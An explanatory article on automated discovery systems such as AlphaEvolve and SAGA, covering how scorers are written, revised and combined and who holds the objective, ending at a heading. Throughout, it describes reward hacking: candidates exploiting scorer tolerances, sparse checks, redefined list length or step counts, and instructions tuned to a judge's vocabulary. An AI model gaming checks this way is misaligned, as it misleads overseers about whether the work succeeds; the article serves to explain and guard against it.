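# From human-written scorers to model-generated objectives in automated discovery systems

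## What automated discovery systems do and who decides what counts as success

An automated discovery system is software that searches for new results in science, mathematics or engineering by producing many candidate answers, testing them, and building further candidates on those that did well. A candidate can be a program, a molecule, a hypothesis or a plan for an experiment. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the DENDRAL project of the 1960s, which inferred the structure of molecules from rules written for that one task, and to the BACON programs of the 1980s, which rediscovered known laws from data. Evolutionary programs later produced new candidates by mutation (small random changes) and crossover (splicing two candidates together). In recent systems, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text and code, often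 produces the new candidates, according to *Evolutionary Intelligence for Scientific Discovery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Every automated discovery system needs a test that tells good candidates from bad ones, and systems differ in who writes it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name, for which people write the test as a program. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied SAGA, a system in which language models write the test, to drugs and materials. In The AI Scientist, a pipeline of model calls that takes a study from idea to written paper, a model also reviews the finished paper.

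### The search loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that illustrates the parts of an automated discovery system. The goal, meaning the aim that people state in ordinary language, is to draw as many lines as possible between pairs of 50 points without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The objective is the measurable quantity that the search is meant to raise in pursuit of that goal, in this case the number of lines minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. The scorer is the code that calculates this quantity for each candidate. The proposer is the language model, which here writes short programs that draw the figure.

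Here, x is a candidate, f is the scorer, f(x) is the score of x, and P is the archive of candidates and their scores. With a fixed scorer, the search runs as follows.

1. People write down the goal, a starting candidate x₀ and the scorer f. The archive P holds x₀ and its score.
2. The proposer receives the goal and some high-scoring candidates from P, and produces a new candidate x.
3. The scorer runs on x and returns f(x).
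4. The system adds x and f(x) to P and drops weak candidates.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget of time or money runs out. The system then returns the candidate with the highest score.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) compresses this into one formula, which in the present notation reads

x* = arg max f(x), over all x in X,

where X is the set of candidates that the system may produce and x* is the member of X with the highest score. A real run only approximates x*, because the proposer can try no more than a small part of X. The formula also shows where the method stops: it applies only to questions for which somebody can supply f. Algorithms, proofs and computer code meet that condition easily.

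Steps 3 and 4 don't use the proposer's opinion of a candidate. Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends computing the score deterministically in code, without using a language model. For some results, such as a finished research paper, no code can compute a score that anyone would trust. A model may then read the result and give a verdict, and a model used this way is called a judge.

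### When the highest score goes to the wrong candidate

In the problem of the 50 points, the objective nearly matches the goal, which is rare. No program can compute whether a molecule is a safe new antibiotic, so a scorer has to use something computable, such as a prediction of how strongly the molecule inhibits bacteria. A proxy is an objective that stands in for the goal but can diverge from it. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, writes q for the true quality of a candidate, which nobody can compute. People want the candidate with the highest q(x), but the search has no access to q and returns the one with the highest f(x).

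An invented example shows how poorly a score can reflect what people want. Suppose they want a program that quickly draws up timetables for large numbers of jobs. Tests on large cases take too long, so the scorer uses a few cases of 10 jobs each and computes a program's score, f(x), as 1,000 divided by the number of steps it takes per case. The proposer produces three programs. For N jobs, program A takes N² steps and program B takes 50N. Program C prints stored answers to the test cases, taking one step per job.

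| Program | Steps for 10 jobs | Score f(x) | Steps for 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 500 | 2 | 50,000 |
| C | 10 | 100 | no timetable |

People want program B because it needs a twentieth of A's steps on the large case, but it ranks last, while program C ranks first and is useless. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) describe a problem much like program A's in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*. They searched for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem, and they warn that a solver that looks fast at around 100 variables may scale poorly beyond 1,000, where tests can take too much computation to run.

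Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If nobody has selected timetable programs for their speed on 10 jobs, that speed might be a fair guide to their speed on 1,000. But a search for the highest score finds the exceptions, which are fast on 10 jobs and slow on 1,000.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the objective while failing the goal, as program C does. In one real case, which a mathematician described to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve candidate defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, repeated in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), under which reward hacking occurs only where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing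 Sight of the Task*, points out that an exploit can also raise the score and leave quality unchanged. In Wahi's example, an automatic change to a production system's standing instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is only one case, from Wahi's own earlier work, but it is a good reason to prefer the wider definition, because a search that raises the score without improving quality has also failed.

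This can happen without the proposer intending to deceive or having any representation of the scorer's weakness, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing something like program C. After 100 attempts, the chance that the archive contains such a program is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after 500 it exceeds 99%. Its score of 100 then puts it at the top. The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the winner's score overstates its quality, which Akhbari calls the "overfitting tax". The loop can make this worse because high scorers also serve as examples for later candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how one hacked solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents until its strategy has spread through the population.

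A scorer can also be wrong without doing harm. Wahi notes that if f(x) exceeds q(x) by the same amount for every candidate, the ranking and selection stay correct. Errors matter when they change the order of candidates that the proposer can reach.

### A scorer that changes during the search

Anyone who saw program C win would repair the scorer, perhaps by testing each program on fresh cases of 200 jobs. Program A would then need 40,000 steps and program B 10,000, while program C would produce nothing, so the ranking would be correct. Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians routinely made such repairs. They would start a short exploratory run, look at the output and restart with a modified setup. Their work has an inner loop that searches for candidates under the current objectives and an outer loop that revises the objectives.

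Either people or a model can run the outer loop. The search looks like this, where fₜ is the scorer in round t and Pₜ is the archive at the end of that round:

1. People state the goal G, and may add some objectives to start from.
2. In round t, a model reads G and the results so far, Pₜ₋₁, and writes the scorer fₜ.
3. The inner loop runs with fₜ in place of f, and leaves a new archive Pₜ.
4. A model examines Pₜ for faults, for instance candidates that score well but have some property an expert would reject.
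5. The round number t goes up by one, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the outer loop ends.

Du and colleagues give the main argument for this design. Using a fixed scorer assumes that someone knew the right objectives at the start, but in practice scientists keep adjusting them as results come in. They have limited time for this, and the number of possible combinations of objectives and weights is very large.

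However, when the scorer changes between rounds, the scores no longer share a scale. If the best candidate scores 0.7 under f₂ and 0.9 under f₃, the candidates may have improved or the test may have become easier, and only a measure that stayed fixed throughout can show which. The new scorers are also still proxies. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving the outer loop its own objective, a score for scorers, moves the same problem of specification and gaming up one level. Wahi cautions that when someone revises a scorer in response to candidates adapting to it, the process differs from adaptation to a fixed scorer, and a defence designed for one may not control the other.

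### Who holds which decision

Four decisions affect what a discovery system counts as a success: which problem to work on, what objective to pursue, which experiments to run and how to judge the result. Whoever writes the scorer makes one of these decisions. A person or a model holds a decision when their choice takes effect without anyone else's approval.

| Decision | A person holds it when | A model holds it when |
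|---|---|---|
| Problem | someone states the question before the system starts | the system picks the question it will work on |
| Objective | someone writes the scorer, or approves it | a model writes the scorer and the search uses it directly |
| Experiments | someone chooses or approves the tests to run | a model chooses the next test and the system runs it |
| Verdict | someone decides whether the result stands | a judge accepts or rejects the result |

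Deciding which experiments to run matters a great deal in a laboratory, where each test uses money and material. A search over programs hardly involves this decision because it tests every candidate by running the scorer.

The interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built for AlphaEvolve is a mixed case. An assistant model drafts the scorer from a description of the problem, and the user can edit and test the draft before launching a search. The user still holds the objective by the definition above, even if they wrote none of the code, but how much control this gives them depends on how closely they read the draft.

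Surveys of the field tend to combine all these decisions into a single level of autonomy, which can make compatible assessments look like disagreements. For example, two surveys grade The AI Scientist on scales that run from L0 to L4. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at L2 because people keep the authority to verify and accept its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at L4, the level for systems that feed their results back into their next step. These grades are compatible because the first is based on who accepts the results and the second on whether the system uses them to decide what to do next. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) is clearer because it separates who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory platform may move samples and select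 experiments by itself, for example, but still depend on an expert to identify what it has made.

### What people claim when they call a system narrow

People often call discovery systems narrow, meaning that a system is safe to build because they have set its limits in advance. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind of narrow tool, a specialised model that solves one well-defined problem inside a workflow that a scientist leads. A system that runs its own experiments can have similar limits. At level 3 of the six in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the system selects and carries out experiments in a closed loop, but people specify the objective, the available actions and the operational limits.

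Applied to the search loop, the word "narrow" contains three separate claims.

1. People set the task in advance. The goal G exists before the run begins, and the system does not replace it with another.
2. The outputs stay within one domain. Every candidate belongs to a set X that people chose, such as small molecules or programs of a certain form. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* offers a strict instance: in this 2026 work AlphaEvolve could alter a single function, which takes a fixed list of numbers describing a geometric singularity and returns a rank.
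3. The system cannot change what measures success. The measure may be a scorer that the proposer has no means of editing. It may also be an external check, a test whose outcome the system can neither write nor alter, such as a laboratory assay or a proof checker.

Each claim can hold without the others. If a system chose its own theorems but sent every proof to a fixed proof checker, it would no longer have a set task, but its measure of success would still be independent. If a system were told to find an antibiotic and a model rewrote its scorer every round, the task and domain would stay the same while the working measure of success changed.

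The claims can also be true of one run of a system but not of the system as a whole. Akhbari calls a system general when its components stay the same as the problem varies. AlphaEvolve comes close to that, since Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics, with a new scorer for each kind of problem. They also state that it is not a general-purpose solver, because it suits problems that ask for an object with good measurable properties. Someone who calls AlphaEvolve narrow may mean that a single run has one task and one scorer, or that the system suits only some kinds of problem.

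## Searching against a scorer that people wrote

In AlphaEvolve, people write the scorer, called the evaluation function, and language models write the programs it scores. Bäuerle and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, so the objective stays fixed throughout a run.

AlphaEvolve's design comes from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that also had a language model rewrite programs and a scorer select among them (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024). Google DeepMind (2025) describes FunSearch as the first work in which functions written by a language model helped to discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. But FunSearch could evolve only one Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines, with a single score, and its scorer had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines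 in any programming language and raise several scores at once. According to Novikov and colleagues, it also needs only thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions, so each test can take hours, and a scorer can simulate a data centre or train a neural network.

### What the user supplies

The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, an initial program and a scorer. AlphaEvolve may rewrite only the code marked by special comments. The initial program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The scorer is usually a Python function that returns one or more named numbers, where higher is better.

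The user also decides what the evolving program should do. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a "search mode", in which each program is a search method. It gets the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it, and it is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start millions of quick trials. In their "generalizer mode", a program must solve the problem for any size n, and the scorer tests it on a range of sizes. The search mode suits people who want a record-breaking object and don't mind how the program found it. The generalizer mode is harder, but it can produce a pattern that mathematicians are able to prove.

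### One round of the search

Each round starts in the program database, AlphaEvolve's version of the archive, where the system draws one program as the parent and several others as inspiration. If it always drew the highest scorers, the database would soon fill with near copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods. The first, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates by traits other than the score and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. If the best short program scores 0.6 and the best long one scores 0.8, both survive. The second method keeps several populations, called islands, that evolve largely apart, so a strategy that takes over one island does not immediately spread to the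 rest. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system that also uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, which suggests that the method does not depend on one company's code.

The system then builds a prompt from the parent, the other programs, their scores and instructions on how to propose a change. Users can add equations, code or whole papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt includes an earlier image classifier with an accuracy of 0.796, the current one with 0.862, and an instruction to suggest a new idea for improving the code. The language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database, while the scorer stays the same.

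The model returns a list of edits, each containing an exact passage from the parent and its replacement. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite it completely. Novikov and colleagues used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

After applying the edits, the system runs the new program through the scorer. The user can order the tests by difficulty, so that only programs that do well on the easy ones go on to the harder ones. Suppose a quick test takes one minute and the full test takes 10 hours. Giving 1,000 candidates the full test would take 10,000 hours, but if only 50 pass the quick test, the total is about 517 hours. However, the quick test is also a proxy. Program B in the timetable example, which was slow on 10 jobs and fast on 1,000, might never reach the large cases.

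To see which parts of this process matter, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time on a matrix multiplication task. On a geometry task, they removed two, evolution and the added context. Each removal made the results worse, including when the model received the same initial program in every round instead of building on earlier successes. They averaged three runs per setting.

The matrix task also shows that a model can write objectives inside a candidate even when the scorer is fixed. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for methods with fewer multiplications by gradually reducing an error measure, called a loss. The language model rewrote this loss, for instance by adding a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers.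 The outer scorer ran each program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number. It did not use the loss, so a badly designed loss could make a program fail but could not by itself raise its score. The search found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

### A packing problem with a loophole

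In one geometry problem that Novikov and colleagues tried, the score was a sum of radii, and AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 2.6340 to 2.6358. When gains are this small, a slight fault in the scorer can produce a false record. An invented problem that is simple enough to check by hand is to place two circles inside a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

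Let s be the sum of the two circles' radii. The centres can be at most 1 − s apart horizontally and 1 − s apart vertically, so the distance between them is at most √2(1 − s). That distance must also be at least s, or the circles would overlap. So s ≤ 2 − √2, or about 0.5858, and no valid answer can score more.

Computers round decimals, so two circles that exactly touch can appear to overlap very slightly. The person who writes this scorer allows for that with a tolerance of 0.001:

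```python
from math import hypot

TOL = 0.001

def evaluate(c1, c2):                 # each circle is (x, y, r)
    for x, y, r in (c1, c2):
        if min(x, 1 - x, y, 1 - y) < r - TOL:
            return {"score": -1}      # outside the square
    if hypot(c1[0] - c2[0], c1[1] - c2[1]) < c1[2] + c2[2] - TOL:
        return {"score": -1}          # overlapping
    return {"score": c1[2] + c2[2]}
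```

Two candidates pass both tests:

| | Valid candidate | Exploiting candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | (0.2928, 0.2928) and (0.7072, 0.7072) | (0.2927, 0.2927) and (0.7073, 0.7073) |
| Radius of each circle | 0.2928 | 0.2936 |
| Distance between centres | 0.5861 | 0.5863 |
| Score | 0.5856 | 0.5872 |

The exploiting candidate's circles overlap by 0.0009 and stick out of the square by the same amount. Its score is 0.0014 above the true maximum, an error almost as large as the real gain of 0.0018. Anyone can calculate the maximum for two circles and see that the score exceeds it. When the maximum is unknown, as in an open problem, the false result would look like a small, believable improvement.

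A better scorer would shrink both radii until the figure satisfied the conditions with no tolerance, and then add them. The exploiting candidate's score would drop to 0.5854, below that of the valid one. For a final check, the scorer could store the coordinates as exact fractions and compare the squared distance between the centres with the square of s, which involves no rounding. Novikov and colleagues took a similar precaution with matrices. Their scorer rounded every entry of a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number to ensure that the method was exact.

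### Exploited scorers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system would find loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scorer checked it only at certain points. Their example is positivity, the requirement that a function never falls below zero.

Suppose a scorer tests whether a function is nonnegative from 0 to 1 by checking it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes even though it is negative on half of the interval. Checking twice as many points would catch this function, but cos(40πx) would pass the new test. A more secure repair uses a bound on the function's slope. If the slope never exceeds L in absolute value and the points are a distance h apart, then a value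 of at least Lh/2 at every point guarantees that the function is nonnegative on the whole interval.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that evaluation environments need careful and robust design. They found that even a correct scorer could lead the search in a poor direction, because the search sometimes settled on stable but trivial solutions. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they could have counted the touching cylinders and rejected every illegal arrangement. They had more success with a continuous score based on distances, which rewards an arrangement for coming closer to a solution.

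They checked some of their results further after the search. One problem was to find a small set of points containing a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. The size of the space depends on a prime number, and the scorer averaged each candidate's performance over many large primes. When a construction looked promising, they asked another AI system, Deep Think, for a formula giving the size of the set, and compared it with the sizes they had computed for several primes. In one case they then used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument into a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proofs for four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

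Engineers can hold back some test data for the same purpose. Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, scoring candidates with a simulator that replayed past workloads. They then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced the rule across its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, confirming that the simulator had been a good proxy for the real saving.

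Other exploits change what the scorer's code does when it runs. Bäuerle and colleagues describe candidates that receive a high score by returning an unexpected type of data, like the redefined list mentioned earlier. Python's length function calls a method that the object defines, so a candidate that returns an object of its own design can choose the length the scorer receives. In these cases AlphaEvolve influenced the score through the data it returned, without breaking the rule against modifying the evaluation function. A scorer can prevent this by copying the result into an ordinary list before measuring it.

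### How mathematicians revise a scorer

The rule applies only within a run. People can change the scorer freely between runs, and the study by Bäuerle and colleagues shows how much of the work consists of doing so. They spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside Google, then gave it to 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. The mathematicians used it for three months on problems of their choice. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the development team and recorded all of their more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 per participant.

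The experts inside Google usually began with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one, but they still spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In the sphere problem, for example, asking AlphaEvolve for the spheres' positions worked less well than asking it for a time-limited search that improved the positions and its own method together. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. The two findings are compatible because the months went into learning which kinds of setup work, and an experienced user can quickly apply that knowledge to a new problem. Bäuerle and colleagues also put this knowledge into the prompt of the assistant that drafts experiments for new users.

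One conversation in the study shows what a revision involves. A participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts, or hyperplanes, as possible. The score counted the hyperplanes, so it couldn't measure progress between 6 and 5. The participant asked about partial scores, but worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the development team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

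The user chooses the penalty for each missed edge, and that choice can change which candidate scores higher even when the goal stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a complete solution with 6 hyperplanes scores −6, and a candidate with 5 hyperplanes misses 20 edges. With a penalty of 0.01 per missed edge, the incomplete candidate scores −5.2 and beats the complete one, but with a penalty of 0.1 it scores −7 and loses.

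The interface used a language model to check each setup against a list of known exploits, to guard against reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues judged that this was effective at catching common exploits early, but new ones still emerged often during the search. One participant said that closing the loopholes "takes a lot of effort".

The study is limited as evidence because its authors work for the company that built AlphaEvolve, it had no comparison group, and its participants faced no strict limits on computing costs. The participants could afford to find faults by running experiments, while people with smaller budgets might have to find more of them in advance. The authors also acknowledge having limited evidence that their diagnostic tools work.

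### Eleven versions of one experiment

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, by the geometer Gergely Bérczi, records one such series of revisions in detail. The paper is about singularities, which are points where a shape defined by equations has a crossing, a sharp tip or some similar irregularity. Mathematicians try to make the shape smooth through repeated blow-ups, operations that replace part of the shape to separate what meets there. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a rank that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Such functions exist for ordinary numbers, but nobody knows a general one for number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself a certain number of times gives 0.

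Bérczi wrote a simplified simulator of the process and used AlphaEvolve to search for a ranking function based on 26 numerical features of each stage. There were about eleven runs, lasting from three hours to two days. The simulator, features and scorer stayed fixed during each run, and Bérczi revised them between runs. The main versions gave these results:

| Test set | Cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|
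| Several dimensions and characteristics | 84 | 14 solved |
| Dimension 4, characteristic 3 | 71 | 71 solved |
| Same cases, with ranks converted to whole numbers | 71 | 71 solved |
| Enlarged with harder cases | 100 | 100 solved |

The task also changed, so the rise from 14 to 100 does not measure how much the search improved. After the first result, Bérczi narrowed the problem to one dimension and one characteristic. Early definitions of success required the rank to fall at every step, which was too strict even for the simplified process. Later ones required only that the lowest rank so far improve at least once every five steps.

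The third version came closer to the mathematical goal by using whole numbers from zero upwards as ranks, which cannot fall forever. If ranks can be any positive number, they may keep falling without end, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so a falling rank doesn't prove that the process ends. The third version's function passed all 71 cases, but the language model GPT-5.2 Pro then found an equation outside the test set on which the function broke the five-step rule. Bérczi added that equation and other difficult cases to the test set, and the next run produced a function that passed all 100 cases.

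For that last run Bérczi also changed how the scorer combined the cases. If vᵢ is the number of rule violations in case i, the new score was

2 × (number of cases solved) − the sum of tanh(vᵢ/10) over all cases.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 but always stays below it, so the violations in a single case subtract less than 1 point, while solving a case earns 2. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, function A solves 99 and has 40 violations in the other one, while function B solves 97 and has 10 violations in each of the other three. Counting violations favours B, which has 30 to A's 40. The new formula favours A, giving it about 197.0 points and B about 191.7.

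Several early runs produced an exploit. The ranking function had access to the number of exceptional divisors, the pieces that blow-ups add to the shape. This number grew over time, so a candidate could use it to count steps and lower the rank at each one without measuring any improvement in the singularity. Bérczi restricted the function to a fixed set of features of the current stage and had the scorer run it twice on the same input to check that the outputs matched.

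This still left some information about the past. One permitted feature adds up the weights of the current exceptional divisors, and under the simulator's rules this total grows as long as successive blow-ups use the same direction. Bérczi has a mathematical reason for allowing such features, since genuine methods for removing singularities keep the same kind of record. A program cannot decide whether such a feature is a legitimate part of the answer or a loophole, because that requires knowing what a proof would need.

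Bérczi concludes that a ranking function found this way cannot be understood apart from the test set, the features, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping rules. Adjusting these choices took the most time of any part of the project. The perfect score on 100 cases led to an unproven conjecture about a restricted family of singularities. The simulator is not a faithful model of the geometry.

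Language models wrote much of the code for these scorers, but Bérczi repeatedly checked and edited it, and so still held the objective.

### Letting a model grade part of the result

AlphaEvolve can also use a language model for part of the scoring. Some desirable properties are hard to express in code, and Novikov and colleagues give a program's simplicity as an example. A separate call to a language model can grade such a property, and the system either adds the grade to the other scores or uses it to discard candidates that fail a criterion.

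A model that only discards candidates may reject a good one, but it cannot raise the score of a bad circle packing. If a model's grade counts as a score, a program can survive and become a parent because the model rated it highly, even if its other scores are ordinary. The grader also reads the names and comments that the proposer wrote, so a search could come to favour ones that make a program look simple. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the weaknesses that their searches exploited.

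This is an early and partial transfer of the objective to a model. A person still decides whether to use a grader and which property it should assess, but the search acts on the grades without a person approving them. Novikov and colleagues had not optimised AlphaEvolve for this kind of evaluation, and code still computed the main scores in their reported results. SAGA goes further, because its models choose which properties to measure and write the scoring code.

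## Combining many model-written scores into one ranking

When a system keeps writing new objectives during a search, as Du and colleagues' SAGA does, it soon has several scorers that rank the same candidates differently. The outer loop then has to set each scorer's weight. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed doing this with consensus objective aggregation, which keeps every objective, turns each one's scores into a ranking, and averages the rankings, giving more weight to those that agree with the rest.

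Rankings allow objectives that use different units to be combined. One objective may return a number of steps and another a penalty between 0 and 1, and if they were added directly, the one with larger values would dominate the sum. But a ranking discards margins, so a candidate that beats the next one by a factor of ten gains the same single place as one that beats it by 1%.

Each objective is a Python function that reads stored test results and returns one number, where lower is better. When a model writes a new objective, the system can therefore re-rank all the old candidates without running more tests. This partly solves the problem that scores from different rounds share no scale, because all candidates are ranked under the same current set of objectives. But a candidate's rank is relative to the other candidates, so it can't show whether the whole archive has improved.

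### How the method weights and combines rankings

Suppose there are K objectives and n candidates, which Zhang and colleagues call designs.

1. Each objective i ranks the designs. Rᵢⱼ is the place of design j, from 0 for the best to n − 1 for the worst.
2. For every two objectives i and k, the system computes their Kendall correlation, τᵢₖ. This is the number of pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
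3. The agreement of objective i, written mᵢ, is the median of its correlations with all the other objectives.
4. The weight of objective i is

wᵢ = max(mᵢ, 0) × 0.9^aᵢ / Σₖ [max(mₖ, 0) × 0.9^aₖ],

where aᵢ is its age, counted in rounds back from the newest objective. The function max(mᵢ, 0) replaces a negative median with zero. If every objective ends up with zero, they all receive equal weight.

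5. The consensus score of design j is

Cⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ × Rᵢⱼ / (n − 1),

and the design with the lowest score comes first.

The last step is a weighted Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's places across the rankings. *What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on ranking language-processing systems across many tests, gives reasons for using it. The ideal combined ranking disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs of candidates, but finding it is generally too slow when there are many candidates. A Borda count is quick, and its total disagreement is at most five times the minimum. It also estimates the ideal ranking well from few inputs under standard statistical models, which treat each ranking as a noisy copy of one true order. Averaging cancels noise that differs between rankings, but not an error that most of them share.

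### A case worked by hand

Four objectives of equal age rank designs A, B, C and D. Because the ages are equal, the factor 0.9^aᵢ cancels out.

| Objective | Ranking, best first | Correlations with the other three | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67, 0.67, −1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A, C, B, D | 0.67, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | 0.67, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
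| 4 | D, C, B, A | −1, −0.67, −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

Four designs make six pairs. Objectives 1 and 2 put five of them in the same order and differ only on B and C, so their correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The three positive medians add up to 1.33, so objective 1 has a weight of 0.67/1.33, or 0.5.

Design B has places 1, 2, 0 and 2 under the four objectives, so its consensus score is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 + 0 × 2/3, or 0.33. Design A scores 0.08, C scores 0.58 and D scores 1. A ranks first because its score is lowest.

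Objective 4 has no influence on this result, which is an advantage if objective 4 is faulty. But suppose people want a program for large problems, and objectives 1 to 3 measure speed on small ones while only objective 4 covers large ones. Design D may then be the best of the four, yet the method ranks it last. The formulas don't include the goal, because an objective's weight depends only on its age and on how closely its ranking resembles the others.

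The result also depends on how many objectives of each kind a model writes. If it adds three more that rank the designs D, C, B, A, the median for objective 4 rises to 0.17, while the medians for objectives 1 to 3 all become negative. Objectives 1 to 3 then lose all their weight, and D wins without any new tests.

### The search for a 3-SAT solver

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. It has N variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solution gives every variable a value so that at least one of the three statements in each clause holds.

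The new search started from a solver described in *Efficient Solution of Boolean Satisfiability Problems with Digital MemComputing* (2020), by Bearden, Pei and Di Ventra. The solver represents each variable as a number between −1 and 1 and uses a set of equations to adjust all the numbers in small steps. Additional memory values increase the pressure on clauses that stay unsatisfied. Each design in the new search is a program with modified equations. Di Ventra declared in the 2020 paper that he had co-founded a company to commercialise this technology.

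Four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, share the work. A planner reads the ranked designs and picks some to build on, a designer writes new solver code, an objective agent writes new objectives, and a meta-agent reviews the objectives. A conventional optimiser tunes the numerical settings of promising designs.

People set fixed tests, in which the system runs each design on 100 random problems per size. Sizes range from 10 to 2,560 variables, each about 1.4 times the one before. The problems are "planted", meaning the generator builds each one around a hidden solution. A design reaches a given size if it solves more than half of the problems of that size within a step limit. All designs can try sizes up to 640, but only those with a good enough consensus score go on to 1,280 and then 2,560. The ranking therefore affects what evidence the system collects as well as which designs it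 builds on.

The main search combined several separate searches and retained 414 designs. It had 42 objectives, of which people wrote only the initial one.

### When most of the objectives share a fault

In *Supplementary Information for "Scientific discovery as meta-optimization"*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra report that 16 similar objectives held 55% of the weight when they merged their separate searches. Objective 0, written by a human, predicts how many steps a design would need at 2,000 variables from its results at smaller sizes. Objectives 1 to 15, written by the model, largely refined this approach. These 16 made up half of the 32 objectives then in use and had an average correlation of 0.561 with one another. They favoured designs that did well on small problems, even if those designs scaled poorly beyond 1,000 variables.

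Ageing was too slow to correct this, because an objective keeps about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of its original factor after ten rounds. A new objective that resembles the old group also starts with a high agreement score, so new members can replace those that have aged.

The early objectives also shared the error of rewarding a lower fraction of unsolved problems as a sign of greater reliability. That fraction mostly reflects when the test stopped, because each test ends as soon as a design has solved more than half of the problems. Successful tests therefore commonly record an unsolved fraction of 0.49.

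Zhang and colleagues warn that weighting by agreement can reinforce shared biases, especially when one language model writes all the objectives. The experiment used one model throughout, but that may not be the only reason for any similarity between objectives, because the objective agent also saw the existing objectives whenever it wrote a new one and could have copied their approach. Runs in which different models write objectives without seeing each other's work could separate these explanations.

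The weighting removed some objectives that disagreed with the others. Objective 32 had a negative median correlation, so the formula gave it no weight. Objective 17 rewarded designs with good solve rates at many small sizes, even if they failed badly at larger ones. It ranked design 340, the consensus winner, 390th out of 414. Design 340 later performed well on large problems that the search had not used, which is stronger evidence against objective 17 than its disagreement with the consensus. The hand-worked case shows that such disagreement doesn't by itself prove an objective wrong.

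### Who checks the objectives?

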